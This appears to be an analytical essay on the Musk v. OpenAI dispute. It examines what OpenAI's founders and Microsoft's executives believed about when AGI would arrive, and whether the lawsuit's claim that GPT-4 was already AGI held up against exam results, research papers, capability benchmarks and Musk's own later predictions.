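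Companies write warnings like this partly to protect themselves from disappointed investors, but OpenAI could have done that without mentioning a post-AGI world. Somebody there evidently thought AGI could arrive while the investors still held their shares, or wanted the investors to think so. The warning could also attract investors, because a company that might make money obsolete sounds like a very big opportunity.

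Altman's covering email, Exhibit 236, however, suggests that he was not certain of AGI. He added that he might want shares if OpenAI turned out not to be building it, which he would have had no reason to say if he had been certain. On the same day, he was preparing for both a future in which money might lose its meaning and one in which he would still want it.

Birchall, Musk's money manager, called the terms a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" when Zilis forwarded them, and thought they were hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, reacted similarly to the cap on investors' profits in July 2019, writing that it was larger than 90% of public companies and "not terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the founders either thought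 this was possible or were giving up very little.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote his journal for himself, but lawyers entered parts of it as exhibits over two days of the trial (Cohen, *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*). The published passages contain neither forecasts of AGI nor doubts about it. They are mostly about Musk, money and the structure of the company, although those were also the subjects the lawyers were looking for.

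The best-known line is Brockman's question from 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" It does not fit well with a belief that AGI would soon change everything, including what money was for. A year later, OpenAI was warning investors that AGI might change the role of money. Brockman may have wanted a fortune in case AGI didn't arrive, or he may not have considered how wanting one fitted with expecting AGI. He and Sutskever admitted to that kind of carelessness within weeks of the question.

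Brockman's notes can be hard to interpret, even though he wrote them for himself. On 6 November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers cited this note when she refused to dismiss the fraud claim in January 2026, writing that Brockman's notes could be read to suggest that he intended to deceive Musk. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, pointed out that some interpretations are innocent. OpenAI argued that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break.

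On that sentence alone, OpenAI has the better argument. But later in the entry Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used such passages at the trial to suggest that Brockman knew a for-profit company would make him and Altman "liars". Since the two sides' lawyers disagreed this much about Brockman's plans for the next three months, the journal is unlikely to settle what he thought about AGI in ten years.

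### What Microsoft's executives thought

Microsoft's executives had no reason to flatter OpenAI in emails to one another. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, wrote in January 2018 that he had seen no sign of an "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the year before. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* (2026) described similar doubts among other executives.

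Shum's assessment is compatible with the founders' forecasts. He visited before the Dota win and before Sutskever wrote down any dates, and Sutskever also thought that key ideas were missing. The two men could have agreed completely about the state of OpenAI's research in 2017, and Shum didn't say what he expected by 2025.

Microsoft's executives were mostly thinking about business. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wrote that Microsoft would need more than $500 million in extra revenue to justify Altman's request. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", but admitted that it was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist who had spoken to Brockman over Skype, suspected that OpenAI was using Dota to show "how AI can crush humans" because Musk wanted people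 to worry about AI's power. Horvitz was guessing, but he apparently took Musk's alarm to be genuine.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but its executives could have done so without expecting AGI soon. Their own explanations concerned Google's lead and the promise of OpenAI's research. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that June, Scott wrote that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, as reported by Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. This email came out in an antitrust case against Google, so neither Musk nor OpenAI selected it. Nadella later testified that he and Scott found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, and Hood expected most of the money to come from selling computing.

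### What the witnesses remembered

Testimony from 2026 adds little about the founders' beliefs, because the witnesses were recalling events from eight or more years earlier and had a great deal at stake. Brockman said his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, Bloomberg Law reported, and Musk owned a competitor. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The columnist who quoted her in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had not seen a document that settled the matter.

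Brockman testified that "Elon's engagement depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed," according to Lopatto (2026). The testimony helped OpenAI, because it made Musk look like an investor who had lost interest rather than a donor whose partners had betrayed him. But Musk's emails from 2018 support Brockman's account. If Brockman was right, Musk's gloom that year was about OpenAI's chances and is weak evidence of when he expected AGI.

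Musk and OpenAI interpreted the founders' messages differently. In his federal *Complaint* (2024), Musk said that Altman had "sold" him the idea of a nonprofit that would be a counterweight to DeepMind in the race for AGI, implying that Altman used Musk's fears to get his money. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". It used the emails to argue that everyone, including Musk, had known that AGI would cost more than a charity could raise.

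Musk's and OpenAI's accounts both depend on AGI being worth fighting over. Musk said he gave money because of the race to build it, and OpenAI said it changed its structure because of the cost. Neither side needed to ask a witness whether he had really expected AGI by 2025, and no published report of the testimony includes that question.

### A real chance or an expectation?

The founders' behavior is evidence that they sincerely believed AGI had a real chance of arriving within ten years, but it cannot show whether they thought the chance was 15% or 50%. The stakes were so high that even a founder who put it at 15% in 2017 would have had good reason to look for billions of dollars, refuse to let one man control the result, and warn investors that money might lose its meaning.

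A founder who confidently expected AGI would have settled who controlled it before discussing how to divide the shares. He would have cared less about a return in two or three years, and he would not have reserved the right to change his mind about shares in case AGI never came. The founders' actual choices all count against a confident expectation, though they are not conclusive, because people are often inconsistent.

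The evidence of sincere belief is strongest for Sutskever. He explained his reasoning in detail, made a similar claim in public in 2018, and risked losing OpenAI's largest donor over the control of AGI. Brockman took the same risk, but the only number he gave was for what other people could believe, and his journal shows that he wanted many other things from OpenAI.

There is less evidence of what Altman believed. He defended limits on control before the other two did, and in 2018 he allowed for AGI either arriving or not. But the messages include no private estimate from him of when it would arrive, and two of his closest colleagues did not know whether AGI was what mattered most to him.

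Musk's fear of DeepMind seems genuine, since he also expressed it to people at Neuralink who had no part in the negotiations. His spending is harder to reconcile with that fear. He gave OpenAI about $16 million in 2017 and stopped his quarterly donations during the argument over control, while telling Brockman that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. Perhaps he doubted that AGI was close, or perhaps he believed it was close but refused to pay for an AGI that he would not control.

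## Why did the lawsuit claim that GPT-4 was already AGI, and was it right?

Elon Musk's lawyers claimed that GPT-4 was AGI because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. If a judge had agreed, Microsoft would have had no right to GPT-4. No judge ruled on the question. The claim was clearly wrong by OpenAI's published definition of AGI. It is easier to defend if AGI only means a system that can attempt a very wide range of tasks, but Musk's predictions since 2024 suggest that he doesn't use the word that way.

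### What Microsoft's licence left out

In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI wrote on its website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and that the board of its nonprofit would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. Musk's lawyers quoted both statements in the state-court *Complaint* of 29 February 2024. They argued that Microsoft had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no rights to GPT-4.

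One obstacle to the claim was that OpenAI's board had never declared GPT-4 to be AGI. Musk's lawyers argued that the board could not be trusted to do so. The previous board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. The lawyers alleged that Altman had picked the replacements with Microsoft's approval, and that the new directors lacked the expertise to recognize AGI and had strong reasons to delay announcing it. They wrote that AGI would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always "a day away". They therefore asked the judge to decide in the board's place.

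They had a point about the incentives, because under this arrangement OpenAI would risk its most valuable partnership by announcing that it had achieved AGI. But the board's incentive to stay quiet is not evidence that OpenAI had achieved it.

The request was also legally awkward because Microsoft was not a defendant in the state case, so the judge would have been deciding the scope of Microsoft's licence in its absence. Musk was not a party to that licence, and relied instead on what he called the Founding Agreement, an alleged promise by Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI would develop AGI as a nonprofit and share its technology unless safety required otherwise. If GPT-4 was AGI, licensing it to Microsoft looked like a direct breach of that promise.

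Musk could have won without proving that GPT-4 was AGI, because his lawyers also accused OpenAI of breaking the Founding Agreement by keeping GPT-4's design secret, charging for access to it and giving Microsoft a board seat. The AGI claim mattered mainly for one remedy, the loss of Microsoft's rights.

### Exam scores as evidence

Musk's lawyers wrote that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm". As evidence, they cited its exam results and a paper by Microsoft researchers. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It had also scored 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. The lawyers concluded that it was better at reasoning than the average human.

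The lawsuit selected flattering results from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The same report also lists a rating of 392 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, which put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high-school students, GPT-4 scored 30 points out of 150, fewer than a student gets for leaving every question blank.

The bar result was also less impressive than it looked. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez pointed out that the 90th percentile figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of July candidates. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's daily work.

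A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many things the exam does not test, such as keeping track of a case for a year. Examiners can rely on this because they have long experience of people. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any candidate has read, and its skills did not occur in the same combinations as a person's, so a high score was much weaker evidence of what else it could do.

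The lawyers also changed OpenAI's definition of AGI. They quoted the Charter's standard of "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but described GPT-4 as superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". This replaced "most" work with "a wide variety" of tasks and left out autonomy. Elsewhere they used a looser definition of their own, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human".

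### The rumors about Q*

Musk's lawyers said even less about why Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an unreleased OpenAI project, might be AGI. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI employees had written to the board about the project's power. The lawyers admitted it was "not clear" what Q* was, but suggested it might "now or in the future" be part of a more striking example of AGI than GPT-4. They asked the judge to rule that Q*, or other OpenAI models in development, lay outside Microsoft's licence.

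The lawyers based their guess about what Q* might do on its name. They noted that GPT-4 produced its output piece by piece and could not go back to correct a wrong turn, whereas A*, an old route-finding algorithm, could deal with dead ends. This was a reasonable guess about the direction of OpenAI's research, but in making it they admitted that GPT-4 had an important weakness. They also left out Reuters' report that Q* was solving mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students.

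They alleged, again "on information and belief", that the board had fired Altman partly because of a breakthrough in realizing AGI. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for that review and published only a summary, but no later testimony has supported the breakthrough theory.

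In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. If o1 came out of Q*, as seems likely, the project was an important advance, but it did not lead OpenAI's board to declare AGI.

### How OpenAI answered

The day after Musk sued, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI. Axios' *Memos* (2024) quotes his two arguments. First, GPT-4 could solve small tasks in many jobs, but the ratio of human work to GPT-4's work in the economy was still "staggeringly high". Second, an AGI would be highly autonomous and able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", which he said GPT-4 could not do.

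Neither argument is quite right. How much work people give a system depends on its price and how long it has been on sale, as well as on its ability, so a real AGI would have done very little of the world's work in its first year too. The demand for novel solutions is stricter than anything in the Charter, since most people do economically valuable work without solving a longstanding challenge. Kwon's remark about small tasks was the better argument, because most jobs require people to connect many such tasks over days or months.

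OpenAI's response in court was much briefer. *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which OpenAI filed on 6 March, describes Musk's request for a ruling that OpenAI's technology "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and adds in brackets, "when it does not". OpenAI's lawyers put more effort into arguing that the Founding Agreement did not exist.

On 27 March, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and, if that failed, to strike out the requests for rulings on AGI. It argued that courts should decide real disputes, and that whether an unfinished system was AGI was a hypothetical and formless question. "Musk does not even know what Q* is," its lawyers wrote, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyers replied that if a court could not examine technology still in development, OpenAI could avoid review by keeping it in development forever.

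OpenAI's objection was strong for Q* but weaker for GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year. Experts could have testified about what GPT-4 could do. Choosing a definition of AGI would have been harder, and the court would have needed the licence itself to do that.

OpenAI had a financial reason to deny that GPT-4 was AGI, so its denials don't settle whether it was. But the company never treated GPT-4 as the end of its work. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI called the model a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", even though it was boasting in the same case about how much it had achieved without Musk.

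### What happened to the claim in court

The state court never decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyers dropped the case in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and kept the right to file it again. A win for Musk at that hearing would not have shown that GPT-4 was AGI, because at that stage a California judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim.

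Musk raised the issue again, more broadly, in his federal suit that August. According to HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he used his fifteenth count to ask first whether Microsoft's exclusive licence was valid. If it was, he wanted the court to say whether GPT-4, its later versions GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's next models were AGI and therefore outside the licence. The Decoder (2024) also reported that he asked the court to decide whether OpenAI's latest systems had already reached AGI.

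That order of questions shows how the case was changing, since nobody would need to define AGI if the licence was invalid. In November, when Musk added Microsoft as a defendant, he asked the court to void the licence outright, as The Star's *Musk expands lawsuit against OpenAI, adding Microsoft and antitrust claims* (2024) reported. He also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to monopolize the market for generative AI. His lawyers could now attack Microsoft's rights in several ways without proving anything about GPT-4's intelligence.

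By May 2025 Musk's lawyers were writing mostly about OpenAI's corporate form. In the opening pages of the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), they warned that the nonprofit was "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". Later pages may have kept some of the earlier language about AGI, but it played no visible part in the rulings that shaped the trial. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion, the threshold question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She called it a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

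Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the question for a jury at the January 2026 hearing was whether Altman had promised Musk not to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk still wanted the court to void Microsoft's licence then, according to TechSpot. But neither of the two claims that the jury rejected as filed too late required deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

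### How the AGI exclusion lost its force

In December 2024, while the case was going on, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. By that definition, even a brilliant system was not AGI if it made no money, and GPT-4 was nowhere near it because OpenAI was losing money.

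The companies replaced these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and gave Microsoft a 27% stake, a figure reported by Bloomberg Government. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. More importantly, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

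From then on, Microsoft would have lost much less from a finding of AGI. The finding would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030, but Microsoft would have kept its access to the models. The exclusion on which Musk had based his first lawsuit was therefore mostly gone six months before the trial.

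In April 2026 the companies weakened the link again. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share its revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology progresses. As a result, neither company has much to gain from arguing in court about which model counts as AGI.

This history gives some support to Musk's complaint about incentives. In 2024 OpenAI's board could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars by declaring AGI. The companies evidently considered that a problem, because they first brought in outside experts and then removed most of the consequences of a declaration. But they did so by letting Microsoft keep the technology, which is the opposite of what Musk wanted.

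### What the "Sparks" researchers claimed

The strongest evidence in Musk's first complaint came from Microsoft researchers. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. The colleagues included Eric Horvitz, who had once suspected OpenAI of using Dota to frighten people about AI. *Sparks* said that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

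They reached this view by giving GPT-4 unusual problems from many fields, chosen because it was unlikely to have memorized the answers. They asked it to write a poem that proved there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming, and to draw a unicorn using a programming language meant for diagrams. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in a square on the book and putting the laptop on top.

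The researchers measured GPT-4 against a broad description of intelligence that a group of psychologists endorsed in 1994. It includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. They found that GPT-4 did well on much of this but planned poorly and could not learn from experience, because it kept no memory between sessions. It often made mistakes in short calculations unless told to write out the steps.

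In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft's researchers also wrote that calling GPT-4 progress towards AGI did not mean it was close to being able to do everything a human can do, which they acknowledged was one of the usual definitions of AGI. Musk's lawyers left that out. They quoted the paper's description of GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI four times, but wrote in their own words that OpenAI had already "reached the threshold of AGI".

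The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the paper appealed to Musk's lawyers because they would argue that GPT-4 was AGI by Microsoft's own definition. That would have embarrassed Microsoft in front of a jury. But "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was a research paper, not an interpretation of the licence, and even it called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI.

Other researchers thought the paper itself went too far. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that it was an example of companies using research papers as publicity. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that nobody could tell how much of GPT-4's performance came from memory without knowing its training data. The Microsoft researchers conceded that their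 approach was "somewhat subjective and informal".

The worry that GPT-4 had memorized answers was justified in at least one area, coding. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021, when its main training data ended, and none of ten recent ones. Bubeck's team had guarded against this in one of its coding tests by using problems published after the training, and GPT-4 still did well on those. The criticism weakens some of the evidence, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 only repeated what it had read.

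Much of what Musk's lawyers quoted from the paper compared GPT-4 with the earlier ChatGPT. On one mathematics problem, for instance, GPT-4 gave a sound argument and ChatGPT did not. Such comparisons are good evidence that OpenAI had improved its models, but a model can improve greatly without being close to AGI.

### GPT-4 and the Charter

GPT-4 failed both parts of the Charter's definition, high autonomy and superiority at most valuable work.

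METR, a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, provides the best measurement of the first part. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that GPT-4 reaches that rate on tasks that take skilled people about 3.5 minutes.

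Lawyers, accountants and programmers rarely get tasks that take only 3.5 minutes. If a task of about half an hour consisted of ten steps of that length, and GPT-4 had an even chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole task without help about once in a thousand attempts. The true rate could be much higher, because real steps are not independent and a good system can notice and correct some of its mistakes. But GPT-4 would still have needed a person to check its work every few minutes, so it was far from highly autonomous.

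In the same table, METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, about 61 times as long as GPT-4. The size of that improvement suggests that GPT-4 was not yet highly autonomous in 2023.

GPT-4 also did poorly outside software, on the GAIA benchmark. GAIA's questions are simple for people but require several steps, such as finding a document on the web and combining it with another fact. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. Soon after Musk sued, The Decoder cited GAIA against his claim, as evidence that GPT-4's reasoning was a weakness and not a strength.

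GPT-4 also fell far short of outperforming people at most paid work. It had no body, so it couldn't do physical work, which alone may be enough to fail the Charter's test. It couldn't do most office work either. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-4 was two and a half years older than those agents and would almost certainly have done no better.

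### GPT-4 and a looser definition

Musk's lawyers had a better case if AGI only requires breadth. GPT-4 could translate a poem, explain a tax rule, write a short program and suggest a recipe, although its developers had not trained it separately for each task. Famous AI systems before language models, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, were useless outside their specialties. Defining AGI as "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks" therefore captures a real difference between GPT-4 and those earlier systems.

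Two prominent computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, defended this use of the word in an October 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the leading language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later computers were vastly better, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. In their view, people refused to call the models AGI partly because they confused generality with perfection.

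The comparison with ENIAC is helpful, but it also shows the weakness of the argument. ENIAC could in principle run any program that fitted in its memory, and its users knew how to write new ones, whereas GPT-4's users had no reliable way to make it do a task it was bad at. GPT-4 could attempt almost any task in text, but "like a human" should mean succeeding about as often as a human does.

*Levels of AGI*, a paper published by Google DeepMind researchers in November 2023, rates AI systems separately on how general they are and how well they perform. It classes chatbots like ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, roughly equal to an unskilled person or slightly better across a wide range of tasks. "Competent" AGI would have to match at least the median skilled adult on most of them, and according to the paper, nobody had built it. On this scale, Musk's lawyers were right about GPT-4 only if the lowest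 level counts as AGI.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later tried to score AI models more exactly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Other weights would change these totals, but GPT-4 could hardly have reached 100% under any reasonable weighting because it had almost no ability to form lasting memories.

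Breadth was therefore GPT-4's most human-like quality, and the complaint is strongest when it relies on that. But breadth doesn't support the conclusion Musk's lawyers needed. They used a loose definition of AGI to argue that GPT-4 qualified, then assumed a more capable system when explaining why AGI mattered. They had told the judge that AGI might make competition with its owner "nearly impossible" and could be humanity's greatest threat. A system that loses track of a task after a few minutes of work does not fit that description.

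### Musk's own dates since 2024

Within two weeks of suing, Musk publicly predicted that a more powerful kind of AI would arrive the following year. He has kept making similar predictions since.

| Date | Musk's public statement |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and than all humans combined by 2029 |
| April 2024 | AGI, defined as smarter than the smartest human, will probably come in 2025 or within two years |
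| December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and maybe all humans by 2027 or 2028 |
| October 2025 | Grok 5, his own company's next model, has a 10% chance of achieving AGI |
| January 2026 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest |
| March 2026 | Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI (Exhibit 1444) |

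The first three statements do not strictly contradict the lawsuit. AI could have reached the general intelligence of an ordinary human in 2023 and still not exceed the smartest person until 2025. Musk stated the higher standard explicitly in April 2024, when he said "if you define AGI as smarter than the smartest human". He may have used one definition in interviews while his lawyers used another.

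Musk's October 2025 estimate that Grok 5 had a 10% chance of being AGI is much harder to reconcile with the lawsuit. His company had already released Grok 4, which beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on almost every published test. If GPT-4 was AGI, then so was Grok 4, and the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI was close to 100%. Musk also had a commercial reason to exaggerate his model's prospects, so his honest estimate may have been even lower than 10%.

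The post about Tesla is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Musk wrote in the future tense, as if AGI were still to come. But he did not deny that another company had already made it, and "one of the companies" is consistent with OpenAI having been first. On its own, the exhibit would not prove that he had abandoned the claim about GPT-4.

Musk also pushed his predictions back as their dates approached. In March 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he expected it by the end of 2026 or in 2027, so the predicted wait had barely shortened in almost two years. Still, he expected advanced AI much sooner than he had in OpenAI's early years. In 2017 he had publicly estimated that machines would outperform people at everything sometime between 2030 and 2040. If he believed the 2024 lawsuit's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI, his expectations had moved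 even earlier.

### A contract argument or a belief about AGI?

Musk's defenders can reply that the complaint was a legal argument about the meaning of a term in a licence, not a forecast. Lawyers may argue for any reasonable interpretation that helps their client. "On information and belief" is a standard phrase for something a party believes but does not know at first hand. It was appropriate here because Musk had not worked at OpenAI for six years and had not seen GPT-4's design or, apparently, the full licence.

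The reply is partly convincing, because it explains how Musk could sue over GPT-4 in February 2024 and predict AGI for 2025 a few weeks later without lying. It is also a good reason not to add March 2023 to the list of dates that OpenAI's founders gave for AGI. The lawsuit's claim that GPT-4 was AGI is weak evidence of what Musk thought, because he needed that claim to win.

In California, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation. Musk's lawyers had some evidence, but it consisted of selected exam scores and a paper that described GPT-4 as incomplete.

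The argument was not strong as a reading of the contract either. Courts usually interpret a contract according to what the parties meant. GPT-4 did not meet the Charter's definition, which OpenAI had published before it signed the 2020 licence. If the $100 billion definition had already replaced the Charter's when Musk sued, GPT-4 did not meet that one either. Only the loose definition written by Musk's lawyers helped him, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had agreed to it.
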